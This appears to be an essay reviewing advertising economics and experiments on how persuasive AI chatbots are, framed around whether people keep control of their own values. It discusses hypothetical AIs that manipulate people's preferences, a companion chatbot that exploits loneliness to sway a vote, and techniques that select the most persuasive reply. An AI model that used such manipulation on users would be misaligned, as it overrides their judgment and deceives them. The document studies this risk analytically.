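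A person's approval after being persuaded is weak evidence on its own. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes a hypothetical AI that is tasked with satisfying human preferences but can also change them. The AI might turn a person into a fanatic with convenient values, or into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests, and either would endorse the result. The test therefore has to use the person's judgment from before the change, together with the facts the persuader left out and an account of how the persuasion worked.

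The simplest case is a chatbot that gives only true facts for one side. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone can keep a traveler off a plane just by mentioning real, recent crashes. Suppose that a fund company's chatbot talks to 100 households, that its fund would be better for 30 of them, and that it selects true comparisons as efficiently as the prosecutor selects tests. Sixty households move their savings. If they saw the missing facts, 30 would endorse the move and 30 would not. If the households have equal savings, half of the money moved therefore violates the strategy-stealing assumption. Nobody could use the transcripts to tell the two groups apart, because all 60 households received the same kind of evidence. Disclosing who owns the chatbot wouldn't have helped a household that already reasoned like the judge.

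A companion chatbot that plays on loneliness is harder to assess. Suppose a widower talks every evening to a chatbot that praises him and says it shares his interests and would be lost without him. After some months, it says which party it hopes will win, and he votes for that party. El-Sayed and colleagues cite evidence that human-like appeals work especially well on people who are looking for social connection. They also see a risk of deception whenever a system appears to have feelings, because they think it has none.

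The test works better here if we apply it to each change separately. The widower might well endorse having company in the evenings, even after learning exactly how the software works. He is less likely to endorse a vote he cast to please the companion once he knows it raised the subject because he was lonely. A third change is harder to judge. If he has come to care about the companion for its own sake and wants to leave it money, his earlier self might have found that absurd, but he had never had such a companion then. People often come to love things they once expected to dislike. Without a further reason to trust his present judgment over his earlier one, or the reverse, the test doesn't settle whether the bequest is a breach.

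The test is hardest to apply to Christiano's example of an argument found by brute-force search. Suppose a company tries a million arguments for devoting one's life to making the universe more complex, and keeps the one that converts the most people. Eight in ten listeners check each step, find nothing wrong, and endorse their new aim while the argument is fresh in their minds. If they had reflected for as long without hearing it, they would have rejected the aim. They reflect in both cases, and it isn't obvious in which case they are better informed.

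Knowing about the search should make a listener more doubtful. If the argument would convert eight people in ten whether its conclusion was right or wrong, being converted by it is no evidence that the conclusion is right. This case fits well with Moti Gorin's account of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. But people disagree about which reasons are relevant to ultimate values, so they can't easily check whether an argument tracks them. This is Dai's problem of telling correct arguments from merely convincing ones.

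A partial remedy is to ask what would have happened if the persuader had wanted something else. If an equally large search for an argument against complexity would have converted the same people the other way, their new values depend mainly on who ran the search, and their endorsement shouldn't count for much. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* proposes a similar check for AI systems. If a system learns human values honestly, the values people end up with shouldn't depend sensitively on what the system valued at the start. The essay also notes that this check can miss manipulation, because systems with very different aims could all find it useful to turn people into yes-men, and the check would then find no dependence.

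To compare an argument with the best one on the other side, someone has to look for the opposing argument. A person with a capable and loyal AI might ask it to do this before giving anything away. People without one usually have only the argument in front of them, though they can still put off the decision and talk to someone who hasn't heard that argument.

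## Informative and persuasive advertising

Economists have studied advertising longer than any other form of paid persuasion. Kyle Bagwell's *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) surveys about a century of this work, starting with why consumers respond to advertisements.

Economists of the 19th century mostly ignored advertising, partly because the theory of perfect competition assumes that buyers have fixed preferences and already know every price and quality. Such buyers would have no reason to respond to an advertisement, yet General Motors alone spent $2.14 billion advertising its cars and trucks in 2001. The strategy-stealing assumption requires people to keep the same values, which they can do if advertising only gives them information they lack, but not if it changes what they want.

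### Three views of what advertising does

In the first half of the 20th century, most economists who wrote about advertising held the persuasive view, that advertising works by changing tastes. Suppose a woman would pay at most $3 for a jar of face cream, but a campaign makes her willing to pay $5, and she buys it for $4. Dorothea Braithwaite, writing in 1928, would have said that the buyer lost a dollar, because the jar's true value to her is what she would have paid before the campaign. By this standard, a monopolist's advertising can leave buyers better off only if the price falls, perhaps because selling more lowers the firm's unit costs.

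Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1950 that buyers never decide how much advertising they want, because sellers give it away with the product. Advertising contains some information, but the information comes from an interested party, and he concluded that most advertising is persuasion. He also thought advertising helps large firms grow at the expense of small ones. A large firm can afford more advertising, and the extra sales pay for still more. In his account, this process stops short of monopoly because additional advertising eventually achieves less and rivals respond with their own. If he was right, those who start with a small lead in persuasion can end up much wealthier than others.

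The informative view became prominent in the 1960s, largely through economists of the Chicago School. George Stigler argued that shops can charge different prices for the same thing because finding the lowest price takes time and effort. Advertising reduces that effort. Lester Telser tested whether advertising makes buyers loyal. If it does, the most heavily advertised goods should have the most stable market shares, but he found the opposite in food, soap and cosmetics.

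Many advertisements contain no prices and hardly any facts, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. In the 1970s, Phillip Nelson argued that for goods people can judge only by trying them, the mere fact that a firm advertises is informative. A firm that makes good yogurt, for example, gains more from each new customer because the customer comes back, so it can afford to advertise more. Shoppers don't have to work this out. Even if they simply buy what they have seen on television, the firms with the best yogurt gain most from advertising there, so buying advertised yogurt is a sensible habit. Richard Schmalensee objected that bad yogurt may be cheaper to make, in which case its seller would earn more on each pot and might advertise the most.

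On the informative view, advertising helps people get what they already want without changing their values. This partly supports the strategy-stealing assumption, but the seller still chooses which facts to include. The example of the prosecutor and the judge shows how much a persuader can gain from that choice alone.

On the complementary view, tastes also stay fixed, but people enjoy a product more because of its advertising. In a model that Stigler and Gary Becker published in 1977, people don't want goods for themselves. They want things like prestige, which they produce at home from the goods they buy. In its simplest form,

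Z = g(A) × X

where X is the amount of jewelry a person buys, A is the amount of advertising for it, Z is the prestige she gets, and g rises with A. If more advertising doubles g, one necklace brings as much prestige as two did before. She buys more jewelry although she cares about prestige exactly as much as she used to.

Becker and Kevin Murphy (1993) treat advertising as something consumers have preferences about, as they do about the product. In their model, people may dislike an advertisement that still makes them want the product more, which is why television companies compensate viewers with free programs. Bagwell notes that this doesn't cover an objectionable advertisement on a passing bus, which nobody agreed to look at, and that the model's predictions often depend on assumptions about preferences that nobody can observe.

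The complementary view protects the premise of fixed values mostly by definition. Stigler and Becker wrote that advertising leads a household to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product, so their consumer can be deceived and still count as having stable tastes. Suppose a developer's campaign makes selling farmland feel patriotic, and a woman who has always wanted to be a good citizen sells her field. In this model her preferences haven't changed, but her land now serves the developer's ends instead of hers.

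### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith made a much broader claim than Braithwaite's. He argued that in a rich country, production creates the wants it satisfies, partly because people want what their neighbors have and partly because firms advertise. He called this the dependence effect. If he was right, nobody can defend further production by pointing to the wants it satisfies, because those wants wouldn't exist without it.

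Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'*, accepted that most wants come from people's surroundings but denied that this makes them unimportant. People are born wanting little besides food, shelter and sex, and they learn to want other things by seeing people enjoy them. Nobody would long for novels in a world without literature, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek also argued that no single producer determines what people want. Each tries to make its product attractive, but its competitors do the same, and the consumer chooses among them.

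Hayek seems right that a want can come from the surrounding culture and still be a person's own. Otherwise hardly anyone would have values of their own for persuasion to change or for strategy-stealing to protect. His point about rival producers is weaker, because car makers all want people to buy cars and, as Galbraith noted, hardly anybody advertises parks or schools. Hayek's reply would also be less convincing if one persuader had most of a person's attention.

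### Tastes before and after the advertisement

If an advertisement changes a woman's tastes, it isn't obvious whether to judge the result by her old tastes or her new ones. A $4 face cream that she valued at $3 before the advertisement is a bad buy by her old tastes but a bargain by her new ones.

In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) found that a monopolist advertises too much when the advertising raises the price. This holds whether one judges welfare by consumers' tastes before or after the advertising, and even if the monopolist's profits count as a gain to society.

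For example, a monopolist sells 1,000 bars of soap at $2 each, and each bar costs $1 to make. A campaign costing $51 lets it sell 1,010 bars at $2.10. The firm collects an extra $100 on the bars it would have sold anyway and earns $11 on the ten new ones, so its profit rises by $60 after paying for the campaign. But the $100 has only moved from the buyers to the firm. Society gets ten more bars of soap, which cost $10 to make and $51 to promote. Those bars are worth just under $20 by the buyers' tastes before the campaign and just over $21 by their tastes after it. Society therefore loses about $41 by the old tastes and about $40 by the new, although the campaign was profitable.

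Dixit and Norman use the same tastes to judge the outcomes with and without the campaign. Fisher and McGowan objected that the campaign may make the soap itself more enjoyable, as on the complementary view. If regular buyers get ten cents' more pleasure from each of their 1,000 bars, society gains another $100, and the loss of $40 becomes a gain of $60. Shapiro (1980), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman's calculation assumes the soap was already going to the people who would value it most once they had seen the advertisement. This is usually false when there is more than one consumer. For example, someone with a skin complaint may never have heard of the soap, and the calculation leaves out the good that a campaign does by reaching her.

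The two standards nearly agree in the soap example because the campaign changed only ten purchases. They can disagree completely after a large change, such as a conversion to a new cause, so Dixit and Norman's method is of little help with value shifts. The method also measures what consumers and firms gain, whereas the strategy-stealing assumption is about whose ends the money serves.

### Testing the views on yogurt, aspirin and loans

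Bagwell concludes that no single view is right in all settings. Early researchers compared whole industries and found, for example, that those that advertised more earned higher profits. That could mean that advertising protects firms from competition, or that profitable firms have more reason to advertise. Later studies of individual buyers are more useful.

Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, reasoned that people who have eaten a yogurt already know what it's like. Advertisements that give information should therefore mainly affect people who have never tried it, while those that create prestige should affect experienced buyers too. According to Panagiotis Adamopoulos's slides on the paper, the data covered the grocery purchases and television viewing of 2,000 households in two areas from 1986 to 1988, when Yoplait 150 was new.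 Ackerberg found that the advertisements mainly affected people who hadn't tried the brand. He later fitted a model of how shoppers learn about products, in *Advertising, Learning, and Consumer Choice in Experience Good Markets*, and again found that advertising mainly informed them.

This is decent evidence that yogurt advertisements don't change values much. It is weaker evidence that they leave people well informed, because a false claim about the taste would also win over people who had never tried the yogurt and fail with people who had. How well experience protects people from false claims also depends on the product. People can judge a yogurt from a spoonful, but they can take a painkiller for years without learning whether a cheaper one would have worked as well.

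*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) compares how ordinary shoppers and experts buy painkillers. In 2013, the pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. If Bayer's tablets are worth the extra money, because they are better in some way or give people more comfort, people who know about medicines should be willing to pay it too.

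The researchers used records of what American households bought from 2004 to 2011, and surveyed the same households about their jobs and their knowledge of headache remedies. When buying these remedies, the average household chose national brands 26% of the time, and pharmacists chose them 9% of the time. Pharmacists earn more than most people, and richer households generally buy more national brands, so income alone would predict the opposite. After the researchers adjusted for income and other characteristics and compared people shopping in the same chain, area and quarter, pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store's own brand. Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and believed that store brands were just as safe, the difference between health workers and everyone else almost disappeared.

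The extra spending on branded painkillers seems to come largely from mistaken beliefs. Shoppers who overpay want the same thing as pharmacists, a cure for a headache. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone chose as pharmacists and physicians do, and prices stayed the same, the national headache brands would lose half of their profits before fixed costs. The brands currently get that money even though nobody's values have changed.

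The study compares people by what they know, not by which advertisements they have seen, so it can't show that advertising caused the mistakes. The evidence that knowledge matters more for more heavily advertised health products is only suggestive. Bronnenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that a trusted brand might work better because people trust it. In that case, the extra $4.30 buys some real relief, as on the complementary view, and telling people the truth could make them worse off. The effect of expertise also varies by product. Chefs bought store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average household. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced purchases of national brands by only about 2%, which suggests that even experts think some brands are worth paying for.

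Expertise in one kind of product also didn't carry over well to others. Health workers were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt or sugar, although chefs did buy more store-brand painkillers. People without capable AI can learn enough to resist a sales pitch in their own field, but most of what they buy is outside it.

*What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence that advertising can work without informing anyone. A lender in South Africa sent loan offers to 53,194 former clients, mostly working people with no access to ordinary bank credit. It randomly varied the interest rate and eight features of the letter, such as whether it included a photograph and how many example loans it listed. Because the interest rate varied, the researchers could work out how large a rate cut would have had the same effect as each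 feature.

Cutting the interest rate by one percentage point a month raised the share of people who took a loan by 0.3 percentage points, or about 4%. Three features each had about the same effect as a cut of two points, which was a quarter of the rate:

- showing one example loan instead of four
- including a photograph of a woman
- not suggesting any particular use for the money

The typical loan was 1,000 rand, about $150, and most loans ran for four months with interest charged on the full amount. Cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points would therefore save a typical borrower about 80 rand, or $12. The photograph brought in about as many extra borrowers as a $12 discount would have, roughly six for every thousand letters, though this doesn't mean that each borrower valued the photograph at $12.

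These results are hard to explain on the informative view. All the clients had borrowed from this lender within the past two years, so they knew what its loans were like. A letter with fewer examples also attracted more of them, even though it gave them less information. The complementary view could explain the photograph's effect if the photograph made borrowing more pleasant, but it's hard to see why a shorter table would do that. Bertrand and colleagues thought the letters worked better when they appealed to intuition than when they invited deliberation, but called this evidence suggestive because others might classify the features differently.

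The results don't show that anybody's values changed either. The letters' content affected whether people borrowed, but not how much, and the researchers found no sign that the extra borrowers were borrowing less elsewhere or defaulting more often. The simplest reading is that the content changed people's decisions, and they took out loans, typically at an annual rate of about 200%, that they would have turned down if the letter had looked slightly different.

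Bertrand and colleagues drew on a large psychological literature but had only modest success in predicting which features would matter. They concluded that finding out what works in a particular market takes systematic experiments. Their own experiment required printing and posting tens of thousands of letters to test eight features. An AI-equipped persuader can write and test new versions far more cheaply, and doesn't need to understand why the best one works.

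## How much advertising changes what people buy

The ability to write better advertisements helps a persuader only if advertisements change what people do. Economists measure this effect with the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. At an elasticity of 0.01, doubling advertising raises sales by about 0.7%, by the formula economists usually use, so a company that sells $100 million of soup a year would sell about $100.7 million.

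### Television advertising for 288 brands

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) has the most thorough estimates for ordinary groceries. It covers 288 of the 500 best-selling brands in American supermarkets, drugstores and similar shops, and compares each brand's weekly sales in 12,671 stores from 2010 to 2014 with the television advertising shown in each store's area.

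Firms advertise where and when they expect people to buy. Cold remedies sell well in winter and their makers advertise in winter, so someone who simply compared sales with and without advertising would credit the advertisements with sales that the weather caused. Shapiro and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in advertising that come from the clumsy way stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, agencies buy in bulk for many clients, and stations sell leftover slots cheaply in bundles. A brand therefore often gets more advertising in one city or week than another for reasons unrelated to local demand.

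The researchers compared each store with itself over time, allowing for the season, prices and national changes from month to month. Advertisements can also work with a delay, so the researchers treated advertising as a stock that fades by a tenth each week:

A = a₀ + 0.9a₁ + 0.81a₂ + …

where a₀ is this week's advertising, a₁ is last week's, and so on back for a year. The resulting elasticity includes later sales as well as immediate ones.

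The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023. Without the adjustments for store, season and month, the median would have been 0.030, so the adjustments removed more than half of the apparent effect. A separate comparison of counties on either side of a television market's border, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising, gave almost the same median.

About 26% of the brands had an elasticity clearly above zero and 7% had one clearly below it. The other two thirds had estimates that couldn't be distinguished from zero. The most extreme estimates were also the least precise, so the negative ones are weak evidence that advertising reduces sales. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15, perhaps partly because studies that find large effects are more likely to be published. By comparison, a 1% price cut typically raised a brand's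 sales by about 1.6%.

Because these effects are so small, most of the spending doesn't pay for itself. Suppose a brand has median sales of $341 million a year, a median television budget of $10.5 million, and a 30% profit margin before advertising. Doubling the budget would cost another $10.5 million and bring in about $3.3 million of extra sales, or $1 million of profit before subtracting the added advertising cost. Shapiro and colleagues found that an extra week of advertising lost money for more than 80% of brands. At a 30% margin, the median brand lost 88 cents of each dollar it spent on that extra week. Only about a third of brands seemed better off with their whole year's advertising than with none, and many of those estimates were uncertain.

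Firms may keep paying for advertising because managers fear for their jobs if their campaigns are shown not to work, or because everyone in the business assumes it works. So heavy spending on persuasion isn't good evidence that it succeeds.

### Switching off eBay's search advertisements

Many people who click on a search advertisement go on to buy, which can make search advertising look more effective than it is. Someone who types a company's name into a search engine was probably going to its site already, and can usually click on an unpaid link instead. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large experiments in which eBay switched off some of its search advertisements.

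Advertisements on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Those on other searches won over new and occasional users, but most of the money went to reaching regular customers whose purchases the advertisements didn't affect, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without experiments had put the returns several times higher.

### Why returns are so hard to measure

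A company may learn little about its return on advertising even from a large experiment. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 online experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company with that result can't tell a 50% loss from a 50% gain.

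An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), gives the arithmetic. A typical campaign cost 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, it needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even and 35 cents to make a 25% return. The average person spent $7 with the retailer during the campaign, so 35 cents is a large increase, 5%. But most people buy nothing in a given fortnight while a few spend hundreds of dollars, so the standard deviation of spending was $75.

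If N people see the advertisements and another N don't, the standard error of the difference in their average spending is

$75 × √(2/N)

With 100,000 people in each group, the error is about 34 cents, almost as large as the 35-cent effect. An experiment of that size would fail to detect a campaign with a 25% return about three times in four. With a million people in each group, the error falls to 11 cents. The retailer can then distinguish 35 cents from zero, but not from the 28 cents needed to break even. Distinguishing 35 cents from 28 as reliably would take about 50 million people across both groups.

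Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't is less reliable than running an experiment. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each new sale earns $30, it pays for itself by persuading one in 6,000 people who see it. Even a slight tendency to show it to people who were already likely to buy would hide an effect that small.

Because of this noise, a campaign can be quite profitable without anyone being able to prove it, which makes it harder to conclude that advertising doesn't work. The noise also hinders AI-equipped persuaders. Software can write a million versions of an advertisement for very little money, but finding out which one sells the most still takes an enormous number of shoppers. Lewis and Rao expected this to favor the largest firms, the only ones with enough customers to run informative tests.

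### Where the averages may not apply

The 288 brands were mostly well established, and Shapiro and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for new products. There are good reasons to expect larger effects for new products. The yogurt advertisements Ackerberg studied mainly affected people who had never tried the brand, and eBay's advertisements worked on people who seldom used the site. Children may likewise respond more than their parents, because they have tried very few products. Household purchase records can't show whether they do, because they don't separate a child's wishes from an adult's.

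Medicines are different because an advertisement can lead new people to use a whole class of drugs. Shapiro's earlier work on antidepressants found that one company's advertising also raised its rivals' sales, whereas Sinkinson and Starc (2019) found that drug advertising took sales from competitors. Starting an antidepressant is a much bigger decision than switching soup brands, though it may be a very good one for someone who needed treatment.

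When advertising slightly increases sales of an addictive product, it can still have a large effect on a few people. If a campaign persuaded one nonsmoker in a thousand to start smoking, total cigarette sales would rise by less than 1% in a country where 15% of people already smoke. The new smokers might keep buying cigarettes for thirty years, including years when they wished they could stop.

The biggest gap is in measuring effects that build up over decades. Shapiro and colleagues follow each advertisement for only a year, and their method removes any change that happens across the whole country at once. If fifty years of advertising had made all Americans fonder of packaged snacks, the method would treat that as a national trend rather than an effect of advertising. It is suitable for judging whether next month's campaign will pay, but it can't test Galbraith's claim that advertising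 as a whole creates wants.

### Advertisements made by AI

Most experiments with AI-made advertisements count clicks, which are much more common than purchases and so easier to measure. The results are mixed.

Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, used data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. In 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool for making images with AI. People clicked on 0.76% of the advertisements with AI-made images and 0.65% of those with human-made ones. But this difference disappeared when the researchers compared advertisements that the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign. AI-made images did better only if they didn't look like AI. Those that people thought were definitely human-made got about a third more clicks than human-made images that looked equally authentic.

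*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) also found no general advantage. Human pairs and human-AI pairs produced advertisements that ran on the social network X. After 4.9 million views, the two kinds of team had done about equally well.

Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and colleagues compared advertising images made by human experts with AI-edited versions of those images and with images made entirely by AI, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025). On Google's display network, the entirely AI-made images got 19% more clicks than the experts' images, while editing human work with AI didn't help, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Telling people that AI had made the advertisement cut clicks by 31%, more than cancelling the gain.

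Personalization produced smaller gains. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* describes an experiment by Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor with over 21,000 customers of an Indian retailer. Some received a WhatsApp video in which an AI-generated presenter spoke a script written for them. They clicked 9.4% more often than people who got a personalized picture and 6.5% more often than people who got a generic video. Each person saw only one advertisement, so part of the gain may have come from novelty.

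The largest experiment, reported in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), compared two AI models for a Meta tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. The researchers used past advertisements that differed only in their wording to train a model to predict which version would get more clicks, then trained a writing model to score well on those predictions. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers in 2024, those who had the new writing model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a model trained only to imitate good examples. The experiment didn't test whether either model beats a human writer. The researchers work or have worked at Meta, which sells the advertising.

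Jiang and colleagues say they would rather have trained the model on purchases, but purchases were too rare and the data too noisy, which is the same problem Lewis and Rao describe. The model learned to attract clicks instead, and people who click out of curiosity may not buy anything.

Researchers who measured purchases found smaller effects. Exner and colleagues found no significant difference between AI-made and human-made ads in how often people bought something after clicking. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer tried AI-written product titles in its Google ads, and sales fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Other AI-made marketing content in the same paper increased sales, mainly by bringing in more customers. The evidence suggests that AI can match human advertisers at much lower cost and sometimes get more clicks, but it doesn't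 show that AI reliably sells more.

People's stated preferences are more favorable to AI. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose AI-written advertisements built on psychological principles of persuasion over human-written ones 59.1% of the time. But people can like an advertisement without buying the product, and the two kinds did about equally well in an earlier test that matched advertisements to personality.

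### Whether better methods could do much more

Elasticities measured for older advertising methods may not limit what newer methods can do. A television advertisement is the same for everybody and can't answer questions. Shapiro and colleagues allow that better targeting or wording might make advertising profitable. The AI tools in these experiments are also out of date. Taboola's used GPT-3.5 for captions, and Meta's model was a small version of Llama 2.

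The improvements measured so far are still far smaller than advertisers would need. Even if 19% more clicks meant 19% more effect on sales, which is a generous assumption, the median elasticity would rise only from 0.014 to about 0.017. Among brands whose advertising had any positive effect, the median brand's effect would have to be more than five times larger for an average week's advertising to pay for itself.

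People's limited attention constrains new advertising methods as well as old ones. Lewis and Rao estimate that even an intense campaign gets only about 2% of the attention a person gives to advertising. Rival brands with the same software would also partly cancel out each other's gains, because better advertisements don't give people more time to look at them.

This reply seems right for advertisements that have to interrupt people. It is weaker for a chatbot that somebody consults before buying, because the chatbot already has the person's attention and there may be no rival present. The old elasticities are therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of AI-made banners and videos, but a poor guide to the effects of long conversations.

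### Changing brands and changing what a person lives for

A shopper can switch from one soup to another without changing their values or giving up much. If doubling a brand's television advertising raises its sales by only about 1%, similar advertisements probably rarely persuade people to give up their religion or leave their savings to a stranger's cause.

The inference is limited because these studies didn't measure what people ultimately care about. A shopper might also be persuaded to switch soups because the choice matters so little, while a person deciding what to do with their life may go looking for persuasion. Like the older studies of propaganda, the advertising evidence is mostly about brief messages, so it is weak evidence of what a trusted companion could do.

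For the strategy-stealing assumption, the size of the decision matters as well as the number of people persuaded. A household that switches soup brands redirects only a few dollars, but people persuaded to sign over their land may lose most of what they own, even if there are very few of them.

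## How persuasive AI is in controlled experiments

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to spend about ten minutes talking to a chatbot, whereas an advertisement gets a few seconds of a shopper's attention. The results show how persuasive a chatbot can be once it has someone's attention, but not how often it would get that attention outside an experiment.

Most of the experiments share one design. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposal to raise a tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, or to a control group that has no conversation or chats about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again immediately afterwards, and some studies ask again weeks or months later. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation.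 If both groups start at 40, and the persuaded group finishes at 52 and the control group at 42, the effect is 10 points. The control group is needed because people sometimes change their answer just from being asked twice.

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. A move from 45 to 55 also counts the same as a move from 5 to 15, although the first could change a vote and the second probably couldn't.

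### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues in the UK. The paper counts 76,977 participants, while a summary of it gives 42,357, perhaps because many people took part more than once. The newest models tested were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are now well out of date.

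The average version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points in a conversation of about nine minutes. Talking worked better than text alone. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, or about half as much again. The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions:

| What changed | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
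| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Software that picked the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. It added only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained heavily.

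A campaign or a swindler therefore doesn't need the best AI to be persuasive. This makes it easier for anyone with a modest computer and some skill to copy AI persuasion, but people with no AI mainly face more possible persuaders.

The small effect of personal information is surprising, since many people fear that AI will find each person's weak spot. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 debated about as well as human opponents, and clearly better when it had a few personal details. The later estimate of this effect is probably the better guide to a single political chat, because it is based on far more conversations and three ways of personalizing, but it is a poor guide to how persuasive an AI companion would be after a year of talking with someone.

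People may hold most policy opinions loosely, so changing their views of candidates is a harder test of persuasion. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The experiments included more than 5,800 people, according to Argyle's commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025). In the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

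Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that among people who had said they wouldn't vote for the candidate a chatbot was promoting, one in 21 said they would after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and one in 35 after talking to the pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, roughly one in ten switched. A few of them might have switched anyway, and nobody checked how they actually voted. Still, they switched during an election campaign, knowing that the AI would try to persuade them.

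### Contests between AI and people

A chatbot that moves people by 10 points might still do no better than a human campaigner. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuasion from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The results varied a lot, with AI ahead in some studies and people in others.

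Later experiments mostly favor AI, and the mix of studies in the meta-analysis may explain why its result differs. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven compared single written messages instead of conversations. In a single message of at most a few hundred words, AI can't gain an advantage by writing more, or faster, than a person.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models and found them clearly more persuasive than campaign videos. Its two experiments had 19,145 American participants and measured how many people supported a policy. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. When the chatbots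 argued against a higher minimum wage, they moved 13.6% of people, compared with an estimated 5.9% for a video from an earlier study. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and xAI's Grok was the least.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models may account for part of the change. But a chatbot that writes about 600 words and answers questions also has more opportunity to persuade than a person in a video lasting under a minute. The result is therefore more useful to a campaign deciding what to pay for than to someone judging whether AI argues better than a person.

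Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared people and AI models on more equal terms. Both held live text conversations with strangers about the same ten British policies, and the strangers weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best 87 from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

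The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the positions they thought they could argue best, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a £1,000 prize. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and read what the AI would have said in their place at any point.

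| Persuader | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The coaching led debaters to make about 50% more claims per conversation, but any improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human persuader reliably beat the AI.

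The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This may partly explain why the older studies found a tie, since in seven of the 12 comparisons each side supplied only one written message.

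The coaching comes close to a direct test of strategy-stealing for people without AI. The debaters could see the winning strategy in full and were probably better placed to copy it than almost anyone, but they couldn't carry it out because they couldn't type 294 words in a second. The rules made this a little harder by barring them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type while waiting for a reply. A campaign office with a file of good answers might do better.

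The result also covers only persuasion between strangers in text. A doctor or an old friend may have a kind of influence that a fast writer lacks, and the comparison didn't include experienced salespeople. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently.

### Signing petitions and giving money

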